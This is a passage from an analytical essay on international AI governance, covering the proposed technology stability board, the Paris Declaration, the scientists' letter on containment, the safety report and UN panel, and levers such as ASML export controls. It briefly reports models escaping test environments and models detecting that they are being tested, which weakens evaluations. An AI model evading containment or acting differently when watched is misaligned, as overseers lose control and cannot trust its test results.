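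Carney had proposed a different kind of institution, a global "technology stability" body. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a board that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and collect incident reports, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot punish anyone. It agrees on standards with central banks and finance ministries, which then apply them in their own countries.

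A board of this kind could begin work much sooner than a treaty organisation, and its members could revise standards without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. But the financial board can influence banks because American and Chinese regulators belong to it. Without those two countries' regulators, a technology board could write good standards, but they would apply to almost no frontier developers. Solomon's version would also need real authority over releases, and the financial board has never had such authority over banks. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to make control of AI a central subject, so it will have a chance to put the idea directly to the American and Chinese governments.

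On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that cites the September call. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the developers to having ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This matters because the summer's most serious break-in had involved an unreleased prototype. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both governments and companies promised to publish the less sensitive results of their tests.

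On other points the Paris text is weaker than the call. The call was for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, whereas developers in Paris agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The call also suggested an institution that could enable verification, but the Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help. Leaders could ask for more in September because the companies did not have to agree. In Paris they gained the signatures of two leading American developers, apparently by settling for wording that those developers could accept.

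### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with a narrower aim. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that companies should tighten containment before the new body exists.

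David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that the drafters had consulted both AI and security specialists. This probably made the letter stronger, because security specialists have long isolated dangerous software and reported breaches. The signatories could ask for these familiar practices without agreeing on whether AI might one day exterminate humanity. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement in July, had asked for tools to slow AI development, many of which do not exist yet.

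Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act does require developers to report serious incidents, and the code sets short deadlines for these reports. But the Act mainly governs models that a company puts on the European market, and it is doubtful how far it covers a prototype that an American company tests in the United States and never sells. European reports also go to the AI Office, while the scientists wanted a registry that other countries could use. Virkkunen's confidence is hard to reconcile with the call that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed in September, which treated international standards as unfinished work.

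Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not evidence of an existential risk. He may be right about the causes, since several models escaped from badly secured test environments. But a containment standard would address engineering failures, and an incident registry would help settle whether he is right. His objection is much stronger against a halt to AI development than against the letter's requests. No government had created the body by early December, although the Paris signatories had agreed to work towards a common way of classifying incidents.

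### Two scientific panels without a trigger

Governments have also set up two international groups to assess the evidence. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers. Its mandate is to summarise the science without recommending policies. The second full edition, published in February 2026, warned that pre-release tests had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested. It also reported that companies had added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

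The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. Its mandate comes from two 2024 agreements, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, according to a timeline on un.dk. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and on 21 September it said that safeguards were "unravelling" after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response.

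Neither AI group can trigger a decision, and governments can ignore findings they dislike. The governments these groups report to have no common limits to tighten, whereas the ozone panels report to governments that have accepted limits and must regularly reconsider them. The UN panel presents its work to an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries exchange views but do not vote on rules.

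The third request in the leaders' call would partly fill this gap. If governments agreed in advance on a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a complete cyberattack alone, a finding that a model had crossed it would oblige them to meet, though they could still leave without deciding anything. A stronger rule, modelled on Montreal's automatic cuts, might require developers to keep such a model isolated until governments agreed to its release. The states that host the developers would have to accept that rule first, and the United States and China would probably refuse.

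The groups may still be useful before then. They give a small country with no testing institute a summary it can cite, and they make it harder for an official to claim that only a few eccentrics are worried. However, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chairs the safety report, belongs to the UN panel, helped to draft the European code and signed the October letter. Many other experts also took part in more than one of these efforts. Haas would expect an epistemic community to spread its view this way, but politicians who hear the same warning from four bodies may be hearing it from some of the same people.

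### What these governments could withhold

The most obvious way to put pressure on AI companies is to restrict their access to markets. Aguirre wants governments to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Italy tried something similar on a small scale in 2023, when its privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy controls. The European Union is a far larger market, and a company that has spent heavily on data centres will not want to lose it.

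But a company excluded from the European market can keep training its models at home. A ban would mainly limit what Europeans can buy, unless developers lost enough revenue to change their plans. European companies and hospitals would lose tools that their American counterparts kept. Developers know this, and have sometimes withheld new products from Europe while complaining about its rules.

The Netherlands could limit AI training itself by restricting exports of chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Both countries signed the September call. The Dutch government already refuses to let ASML sell these machines to China, largely at Washington's urging. To restrain American developers, it would have to stop sales to the Taiwanese factories that make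 their chips. Machines already in use would keep running for years, ASML would lose its main customers, and the American government could retaliate by cutting off parts that ASML needs. A threat to stop these sales over safety tests would not be believable because carrying it out would do too much damage.

The American government has comparable means of pressure and has been more willing to use them. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The recall of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was not aimed at Europe, but it showed European customers that they could lose access overnight. Much of Europe's computing also runs on American cloud services, so governments that depend on them for tax records and hospitals have to be careful about how they threaten the companies that own them.

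Talent gives these countries another kind of influence. Nearly 70 signatories of the October letter were Canadian, and many researchers at American companies are Europeans. Their home governments cannot order them back, and few of those governments can match their salaries or give them enough computing power. But the governments can offer work to the smaller number who want to study dangerous models without answering to the companies that sell them. Britain's institute has already done this. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on computing power, AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

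Such experts could be especially useful if the United States and China ever wanted to agree on a limit but did not trust each other to keep it. Norway, which has never had nuclear weapons, has done similar work since the early 1970s, when its NORSAR seismic stations began recording other countries' nuclear tests. An AI equivalent would require both governments to let outsiders examine their most valuable models. At present, the British institute has no guaranteed access even to models from Britain's closest ally.
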